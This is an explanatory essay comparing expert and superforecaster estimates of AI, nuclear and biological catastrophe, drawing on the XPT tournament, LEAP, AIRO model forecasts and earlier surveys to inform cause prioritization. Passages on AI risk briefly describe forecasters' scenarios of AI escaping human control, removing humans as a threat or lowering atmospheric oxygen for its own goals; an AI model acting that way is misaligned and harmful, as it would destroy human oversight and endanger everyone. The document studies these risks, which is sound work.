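# Comparing forecasts of AI, nuclear and biological catastrophe to set priorities

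## How the three risks came to be forecast together

Global catastrophic risks are possible events that would kill a large share of humanity, or all of it. Three get most of the field's attention: advanced AI that escapes human control or that someone misuses, nuclear war, and pandemics, especially any that an engineered pathogen might start. Each has its own specialists and literature, but the specialists compete for the same money. A foundation with another ten million dollars to spend on preventing catastrophe has to choose between AI safety (work on keeping AI systems under control), nuclear risk reduction and biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens). Philanthropists call this choice cause prioritization, and a government dividing up staff and budgets faces much the same one.

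Priorities among the three risks depend on how probable each one is, how far money would lower it, and how much others already spend on it. But most arguments about priorities start from a belief about probability, usually an unstated one. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, complained about this in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He said that people in congressional hearings and policy workshops assume the risks are big enough to matter and very rarely give the number they are starting from.

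In 2022 Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute, which he runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked 169 people to give numerical estimates of all three risks, using the same definitions and end dates. They called the exercise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

### One threshold, one date

The organizers spent about six months on definitions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "risk" in the existing literature on AI could mean anything from people finding AI annoying to AI causing human extinction, and forecasts of such different things cannot be usefully compared.

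The XPT defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive at its start die within five years, or about 800 million deaths at today's population. It defined extinction as humanity dying out or the world population falling below 5,000. Participants gave probabilities for each by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

The date matters because risk accumulates. If risk is spread evenly over each period, a 1% chance of disaster between 2022 and 2030 amounts to more than twice as much risk per year as a 4% chance between 2022 and 2100.

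The threshold can matter even more, and an early survey shows how much. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the answers of people attending a conference on the subject in Oxford, who gave their best guesses for the period before 2100 at three levels of severity. These were the median answers for the risks that concern us here:

| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
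|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Respondents gave natural pandemics the highest probability of killing a million people and AI the lowest. For extinction, they ranked AI above natural pandemics, whose probability fell by a factor of 1,200. The AI estimate is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so the typical respondent seems to have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. Based on the same table, a funder who cares about any mass-casualty event could reasonably back a different cause from one who cares only about extinction.

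The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take it "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. The nuclear row covers deaths from all nuclear wars in the period, while the pandemic rows cover only the single worst outbreak, so the rows are not fully comparable. The middle column's threshold of a billion deaths was about 15% of humanity in 2008, with no limit on how many years the deaths could take, so even that column does not match the XPT's definition of a catastrophe.

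The most quoted estimates before the XPT came from one person, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI that does not share human aims, 3.3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% from nuclear war and about one in six from all sources. By his estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe. Karger was concerned that a single author, however careful, knew less about each field than its specialists, and he wanted to know whether they would give similar estimates.

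Ord's figures can't be compared directly with the XPT's. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, points to differences in dates and definitions. The dates matter less. If Ord's 10% for AI were spread evenly over a century, about 8% would fall between 2022 and 2100. The definitions matter more. Ord means "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes extinction but also, for example, a permanent collapse of civilization or a dictatorship that never ends, with billions of people still alive. That is broader than the XPT's extinction, but it doesn't cover everything the XPT counts as a catastrophe. A war that killed a fifth of humanity, and from which the rest recovered, would be a catastrophe in the XPT but not an existential catastrophe for Ord. No single factor converts Ord's figures into the XPT's, because the conversion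 depends on how likely each risk is to end in permanent ruin short of extinction, and that likelihood presumably differs between a misaligned AI and a nuclear war.

### Who took part

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which Williams wrote with the institute. Some of the institute's pages reverse the two numbers, which cannot be right because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI catastrophe.

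Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Those in the XPT had either earned the label in Tetlock's earlier research or done very well in later tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc. Their record comes mostly from questions that resolve within about two years. They are generalists, and few had studied these risks.

The institute found its experts through advertisements and by approaching academic departments, research laboratories and organizations that work on existential risk. Recruiting through the existential-risk organizations probably drew in people more worried than their colleagues. The organizers asked for at least three hours a week over three to four months and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

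The experts varied widely in seniority. Of the 14 people counted as biorisk experts, Williams lists eight as graduate students and one as a professor. Thirty AI experts answered the main question on AI catastrophe, and Karger recalled only about ten nuclear specialists. Participants counted as domain experts only on their own subject, so an AI researcher's forecast of nuclear war was grouped separately from those of the nuclear experts. The superforecasters' medians for AI and nuclear war come from largely the same people, but the domain experts' medians come from different people for each risk, so a gap between them may partly reflect how gloomy each profession is.

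### The four rounds

The organizers wanted arguments as well as numbers, and they had superforecasters and experts work separately before bringing them together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) describes four stages. Participants first submitted forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organizers then put them into separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team, and the members debated the questions again. Finally, everyone submitted individual forecasts once more. The tournament's main results are medians of these last forecasts, so they reflect the private judgments of people who had heard the other group's arguments but did not have to reach a consensus.

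Participants wrote rationales for their own forecasts, and each team then combined its members' reasoning in a shared wiki. According to Williams, a wiki included the strongest argument for the team's median, the reasoning behind the higher and lower forecasts that members found plausible, and the main points of disagreement. Teams held their discussions in writing. Participants who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* remembered slow comment threads with mostly anonymous usernames, and one had wished for calls.

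The institute offered money for good rationales and was also testing bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasively and predicted other participants' views well. The aim was to reward explanations that improved other people's forecasts. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

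Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, often measured by the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If the event does not occur, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 70% scores 0.49; lower scores are better. Organizers cannot score a forecast about the year 2100 in time to reward the person who made it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give this slow feedback as one reason why standard tournaments are poorly suited to the subject.

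For dates after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had proposed the method the year before. In that paper's version, the organizer splits forecasters with good records into two separate teams, and each person tries to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the distance between the prediction and that median.

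Suppose the question is the chance of some disaster by 2100, and the five members of the other team answer 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 40%, so their median is 4%. A forecaster who guessed 5% for that median missed by one point, a squared error of 1. A forecaster who guessed 10% missed by six points, a squared error of 36, so the second forecaster's prize is one thirty-sixth of the first's. If the team member who answered 40% had answered 90%, the median would still be 4%.

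The XPT's one change was to ask participants for their own probability and, separately, for their predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The woman in the example could therefore record 10% as her own view and 4% as her prediction of the others without being penalized for disagreeing. The drawback is that she is rewarded for predicting other people's answers, and her own forecast benefits only indirectly, through the work she did on the question.

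Why should guessing at other people's guesses bring anyone closer to the truth? Karger and colleagues answer with a small model. A forecaster submits a number *f* and ends up with a payoff of

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where θ is the true value, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of the effort *e* that she puts into research. The weight α reflects how much she cares about being right for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for agreeing with the others. Her best *f* lies between her estimate of the truth and her estimate of the average forecast. In the model every forecaster's evidence is noisy but right on average, so she expects the others to land, on average, where her own evidence points. Both estimates are then the same number, and she reports it. A bigger prize makes it worth her while to do more research first.

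The method relies heavily on forecasters being right on average. If a whole group shares a mistake and its members know how the others think, they are rewarded as much for predicting the mistake as for predicting the truth. The proposed safeguard is to recruit only people with strong track records.

They also concede that the game has bad solutions. If three forecasters win only by agreeing, they can all write down zero without doing any research, and none of them gains by changing their answer alone. One forecaster who always does the research is enough to prevent this, provided the others know that such a person is taking part and expect honest research to lead everyone to the same answer. That last condition is doubtful here, because informed people disagree so widely about AI. Private knowledge is another problem, since a fact that the other team lacks doesn't help predict its median.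 Large teams are the remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned each person to a group with prizes for accuracy (measured by Brier score), a group with prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or a control group whose prizes came from a lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better and the units are standard deviations of the control group's accuracy, the median was −0.53 with Brier prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used each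 person's whole range of estimates, Brier prizes did slightly better than reciprocal scoring. So reciprocal scoring gets people to try about as hard as ordinary scoring does, at least on questions less than four weeks out, where data are plentiful. The result may not hold for forecasts that run to the end of the century.

### Why pathogens went into a separate survey

For the biological forecasts, the organizers took the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and put them in surveys before and after it, where participants gave a number and no rationale. The concern was that a team setting out the best case for a pathogen killing a tenth of humanity would, in effect, be writing down how someone might do it. People in the field call knowledge that could help someone cause harm an information hazard. Hadshar traces the concern to the tournament's funders.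 The published figures come from the later survey, which only seven biorisk experts completed.

The teams debated whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, so participants had already discussed biological risk when they filled in the second survey. But no team debated the 10% threshold or extinction, and no wiki records why anyone chose a particular number. The organizers also asked about engineered and natural pathogens separately and never about biological risk as a whole, so the single biological figure shown beside those for AI and nuclear war is the sum of two medians.

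## What forecasters said about each risk

The XPT's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The AI experts gave AI much higher figures on both measures. These are the median forecasts for 2100, which come from Hadshar for AI and for the superforecasters' totals, from the Forecasting Research Institute for nuclear weapons and from Williams for pathogens:

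| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

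The superforecasters judged every risk. Eighty-eight of them answered on AI and nuclear weapons, and 73 completed the later survey on pathogens, so their columns are close to one group's ranking. The expert columns instead combine the answers of 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and seven biorisk experts. Because only seven biorisk experts responded, their median is one person's answer. The bottom row pools experts from all fields.

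The biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction, nearly twice the chance the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons. These figures don't fit Williams's statement that every group in the tournament considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause either catastrophe or extinction.

Nuclear specialists seem to have been about as pessimistic about their own field as other groups were, at least on catastrophe. Nuclear specialists and experts from other fields both gave 8%, experts on existential risk in general gave 7.24%, and 478 members of the public gave 10%.

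### Why the ranking changes with the threshold

Dividing each extinction figure by the catastrophe figure beside it gives a rough estimate of how likely the superforecasters thought each kind of catastrophe was to cause extinction. The results are about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural ones. They are approximate because a ratio of two medians isn't the typical forecaster's ratio. The superforecasters rated nuclear war as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but they rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction because they thought an AI catastrophe was much less likely to leave survivors.

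The teams' written arguments fit this pattern. On nuclear war, forecasters pointed out that a conflict between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would target isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. Many argued similarly that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the two million people who live in the Sahara. But those with higher forecasts replied that an AI might set out to remove humans as a threat, or might make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal. One team's example was an AI that lowered the oxygen level of the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would harm people even in remote places.

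Nuclear experts' and superforecasters' forecasts differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and a factor of seven for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed less about the chance of a nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the climate. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The short-range forecasts weakly support this explanation. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030 at 4% and experts put it at 4.5%, but only four nuclear experts answered.

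Participants also disagreed about what starting rate to use for nuclear war. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Others started from zero, because neither bombing came near the XPT's definition of a catastrophe, and then adjusted upward for near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. One team noted that such choices could change the forecast by a factor of ten or more.

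Forecasters had more historical data on natural pathogens. Teams most often estimated the historical chance of a disease killing over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts were much lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk experts, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. The two groups also gave similar probabilities of a natural pathogen killing a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of 100, the largest relative gap in the table. Excluding the any-cause totals, the largest absolute gap was on AI catastrophe, at almost ten percentage points.

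### Why the date matters too

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe (0.5% against 0.01%). For catastrophes by 2050 the ratio was 2.5, and by 2100 it was 1.9. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it by 2050. Even the AI experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a lower probability (0.35%) than the nuclear experts gave a nuclear one (1%).

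So in 2022 both groups saw AI mostly as a risk for later decades. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31 of that year, a month before ChatGPT came out.

### Do the superforecasters agree with Ord?

Hadshar says that Ord and the superforecasters disagree on the size of the risks but agree that AI is roughly ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and nuclear war roughly ten times as likely as natural causes other than disease.

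The second ratio holds up reasonably well. It is 17 for the superforecasters and 10 for Ord, whose natural risks are mainly asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. The first ratio does not hold up, because the superforecasters put the risk from AI at about 5 times the risk from nuclear war, while Ord puts it at 100 times. They also disagree about whether engineered pathogens are a greater risk than nuclear war. Ord puts the risk from pathogens 33 times higher, while the superforecasters put it at about a seventh of the risk from nuclear war. Ord's broader definition of existential catastrophe could explain some of this, if AI is especially likely to ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. But it seems unlikely to explain all of a 20-fold difference on AI and a more than 200-fold difference on engineered pathogens.

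### The parts do not add up to the whole

The superforecasters' five extinction medians sum to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Their catastrophe medians sum to 7.98%, which is closer to the 9.05% they gave for catastrophe from any cause. The organizers asked for the total as a separate question, so it didn't have to equal the sum of the individual risks.

The median forecasts for individual risks may not add up to the median forecast for total risk, even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people forecast two risks. The first gives 3% for AI and 0.1% for war, the second gives 0.1% for AI and 3% for war, and the third gives 0.1% for each. The median for each risk is 0.1%, and the two medians sum to 0.2%. But the three people's totals are 3.1%, 3.1% and 0.2%, so the median total is 3.1%.

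That effect is strongest when different people worry about different risks. If every risk produced the same order of participants from lowest to highest forecast, the medians would add up exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people in the XPT who gave high figures for one risk tended to give high figures for the others, so arithmetic probably explains only part of the gap. Some participants may have reserved some probability for causes that nobody asked about, and 1% is the sort of round number people choose when they mean "small".

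AI's share of extinction risk, calculated from the superforecasters' published medians, depends on which total is used. AI makes up 38% of their forecast for extinction from any cause, but 81% of the sum of their forecasts for the individual causes.

### Newer forecasts of AI and total risk

Since the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute has set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Respondents gave one probability for a catastrophe from AI and another for one from any cause, using the XPT's definition of a catastrophe.

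They also gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given that something else happens. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute added forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts from four models. AIRO uses the eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, with at most one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a short rationale and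 its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Any catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 9.05% |
| XPT experts, 2022 (AI experts on AI, all experts on any cause) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
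| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| AIRO models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 19% |

The figure was 12% among the XPT's AI experts and 5% among LEAP's, but the two panels contained different people, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried. The XPT recruited partly through existential-risk organizations, and about 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. The XPT's experts also spent months debating the question, while LEAP's answered a survey. Measuring a trend would require asking the same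 people the same question twice, or at least recruiting both panels in the same way.

The near-term forecasts also differ once adjusted for the time they cover. The two panels gave almost the same probability for 2030, but the XPT's experts were forecasting over a little more than eight years and LEAP's over four and a half, so LEAP's probability per year is about 50% higher.

Comparisons within LEAP are more reliable because the same panel considered the scenarios. The experts' estimates of AI risk were five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

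The institute also calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk, which avoids the problem of adding medians. The median expert attributed about 30% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Most of that difference seems to come from higher AI risk, with the other risks roughly unchanged. Subtracting AI risk from the total leaves roughly five percentage points in both the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecasts, and the 30% share in the slow scenario implies something similar. The subtraction is rough for the same reason that the XPT's medians don't add up. Those five points cover nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, so a funder can't use them to tell how the experts would rank nuclear risk against biological risk.

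The AI models' total was nine points higher than that of LEAP's experts, and AI risk accounts for about seven of those points. The models attributed about two-thirds of the century's risk to AI, as the experts did in the rapid scenario. The median covers only four models, and they disagreed considerably. For AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The models search the web and may have read the human forecasts, so their answers are not necessarily independent evidence.

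LEAP's experts and superforecasters thought a much smaller AI disaster was more likely than not. The experts gave a 62% chance, and the superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The public gave only a 35% chance.

### A larger panel on nuclear war

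The XPT had 13 nuclear experts. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* used interviews and surveys to collect forecasts from 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

The later study's threshold of 10 million deaths is about one-eightieth of the XPT's 800 million, so the probability should be higher. Its experts did give a higher figure, 5% by 2045, against 3.4% by 2050 for the XPT's nuclear experts. But its superforecasters gave only 1% to nuclear weapons killing 10 million people by 2045, while the XPT's gave 1.83% to nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Every catastrophe in the XPT's sense would also pass the 10 million mark, and five fewer years are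 not enough to explain the lower figure. Evidently the two samples of superforecasters held different views, or the framing of the question affected their answers. Either way, a twofold difference between risks, such as the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, is no larger than the difference between the two panels.

The experts thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts. The other four were between China and the United States, between India and Pakistan, between Israel and Iran, and on the Korean Peninsula. Participants believed that adopting six policies together, including a crisis communications network and failsafe reviews, would halve the risk.

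### A pandemic made with AI's help

All these comparisons assume that each catastrophe belongs to only one category, an assumption that is weakest when AI contributes to a biological catastrophe. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

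In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a biological catastrophe at 0.3% a year without assuming any advance in AI. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but the paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI gave many non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also strengthened their safeguards and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

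These figures can't be compared directly with the XPT's because the death toll is thousands of times smaller, but they show how hard it is to attribute a catastrophe to one cause. At 1.5% a year, one would expect 15 such epidemics in a thousand years. Three would happen without AI. The other 12 would require both AI and a person to cause the outbreak, so a biosecurity specialist could reasonably count them as biological risk and an AI specialist could reasonably count them as AI risk.

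The surveys differ on when a catastrophe involving AI counts as caused by AI, and some leave forecasters to decide. The XPT asked whether AI would "cause" the deaths, and several teams listed bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways it might. LEAP asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI. AIRO's models forecast catastrophes in which AI is the "proximate cause", meaning the immediate one, which might exclude an attack by a terrorist who took advice from a chatbot. LEAP respondents who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

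Williams found a possible sign of the problem in the XPT. The biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens almost four times the superforecasters' probability of causing a catastrophe by 2100. Yet the experts' median forecast for bioweapon attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by other groups, while the superforecasters' medians were above zero. Perhaps the experts expected the danger to come after 2050, or didn't check that their answers were consistent. Williams suggests they may instead have been thinking of a pathogen released by an AI, which the questions about states and other human groups would not have covered.

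Small changes in how the risks are classified could alter their ranking. The superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2.13% and the combined risk from the two kinds of pathogen at 1.8%. If 0.2 percentage points of the AI figure represent pandemics that an AI helped to start, counting those as biological instead would make the biological risk the larger of the two. And if some participants counted the same pandemic under both risks, the two figures overlap by an amount that nobody has measured.

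## How far the forecasts can be trusted

The XPT's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, and its specialists thought the opposite, so the ranking depends on which group one trusts. We can't wait until 2100 to find out which group was right. Several indirect tests could help decide which deserves more weight, but most of them are weak.

### The questions that have resolved

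The tournament also asked about much nearer dates, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved questions covered AI benchmarks, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

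Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such formulas do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The XPT's headline figures are also medians, so they should benefit in the same way. But pooling forecasts cancels only the errors that differ from person to person, so it can't correct an error about AI that the whole group shares.

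On AI, both groups were wrong in the same direction. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
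| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are best counted as a single result, which favors the experts by somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so a person who misjudged that would have missed every one. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The climate and AI specialists were different people, but both groups expected more progress than the superforecasters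 did. Specialists may generally expect fast progress in their own field, and AI may be a field where it happened.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run, but the correlations were all close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

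### What faster AI progress implies

If the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, perhaps they underestimated the danger for the same reason. Hadshar describes a survey after the tournament that asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly. On that assumption the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, against 0.225% for extinction from AI without it. The experts' median went from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the headline ones because only some participants answered.)

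Assuming AGI by 2070 raises both the experts' and the superforecasters' probabilities of extinction, but the two groups still disagree. The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, while the gap grows from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. Even when superforecasters assume AGI by 2070, they give a lower probability of extinction than the experts give without assuming it.

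The size of the increase is doubtful. As Hadshar quotes it, the later survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" without specifying AI as the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had already put the probability of extinction from any cause at 1%. If many of them took the later question literally, its wording could explain much of the apparent fourfold rise.

The forecasts also seem inconsistent with each other. A forecast of extinction can't be lower than the forecast of extinction given AGI multiplied by the probability of AGI. The superforecasters' figures of 0.225%, and 1% given AGI, therefore imply at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070, and the experts' figures imply at most 33%. Yet Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median date for an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a list of capabilities, was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.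 Medians need not obey this rule exactly. Participants may also have expected the replacement of all human labor to come much later than the listed capabilities, or they may not have checked their answers against each other.

By 2026 the difference between experts' and superforecasters' timelines had largely disappeared, at least on LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This question was new to the panel, so the answers show no trend. But the panel had rated AI's likely importance by 2040 before, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. In nine months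 the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

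### People who predict other people well

Reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what others will say, gives a measure of skill that doesn't require waiting. Researchers call this skill intersubjective accuracy. In the XPT, the people who had more of it were less worried about every source of risk. The table compares the best fifth of each group with the whole group:

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
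|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

Hadshar cites evidence that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, are also more accurate on short-range questions. Superforecasters beat experts on this measure, so if it is also a guide to accuracy about AI risk, the experts' figures for AI should be much lower. But superforecasters did better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know one another's views.

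People also tend to assume that others see things as they do. An expert whose own figure is 3% will probably come closer to guessing the superforecasters' 2% than one whose figure is 40%, whichever of them is right about AI. If predicting other people's forecasts were a good substitute for predicting events, we would hope to see that experts who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions also gave lower estimates of risk, but they did not. I think intersubjective accuracy is a reason to lower the experts' AI figures only slightly.

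Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that participants who gave high figures for one risk may have done so for the others too because of general beliefs about how fragile the world is or how well governments respond to danger. But the experts were not pessimistic about everything. They put extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004%, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure. Karger noted that historical data give a better base rate for this risk than for the others.

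General pessimism distorts comparisons between risks less than it distorts the estimates themselves, because the ratios don't change if every estimate is inflated by the same factor. The extinction forecasts fit this pattern surprisingly well for AI and nuclear weapons. Experts' estimates for both were seven or eight times the superforecasters', so each group put the risk from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't extend to engineered pathogens or to catastrophes short of extinction.

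### Why so few people changed their minds

If two informed groups exchange arguments for months, and each thinks the other knows something, their views should move closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will ever prove them wrong. As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

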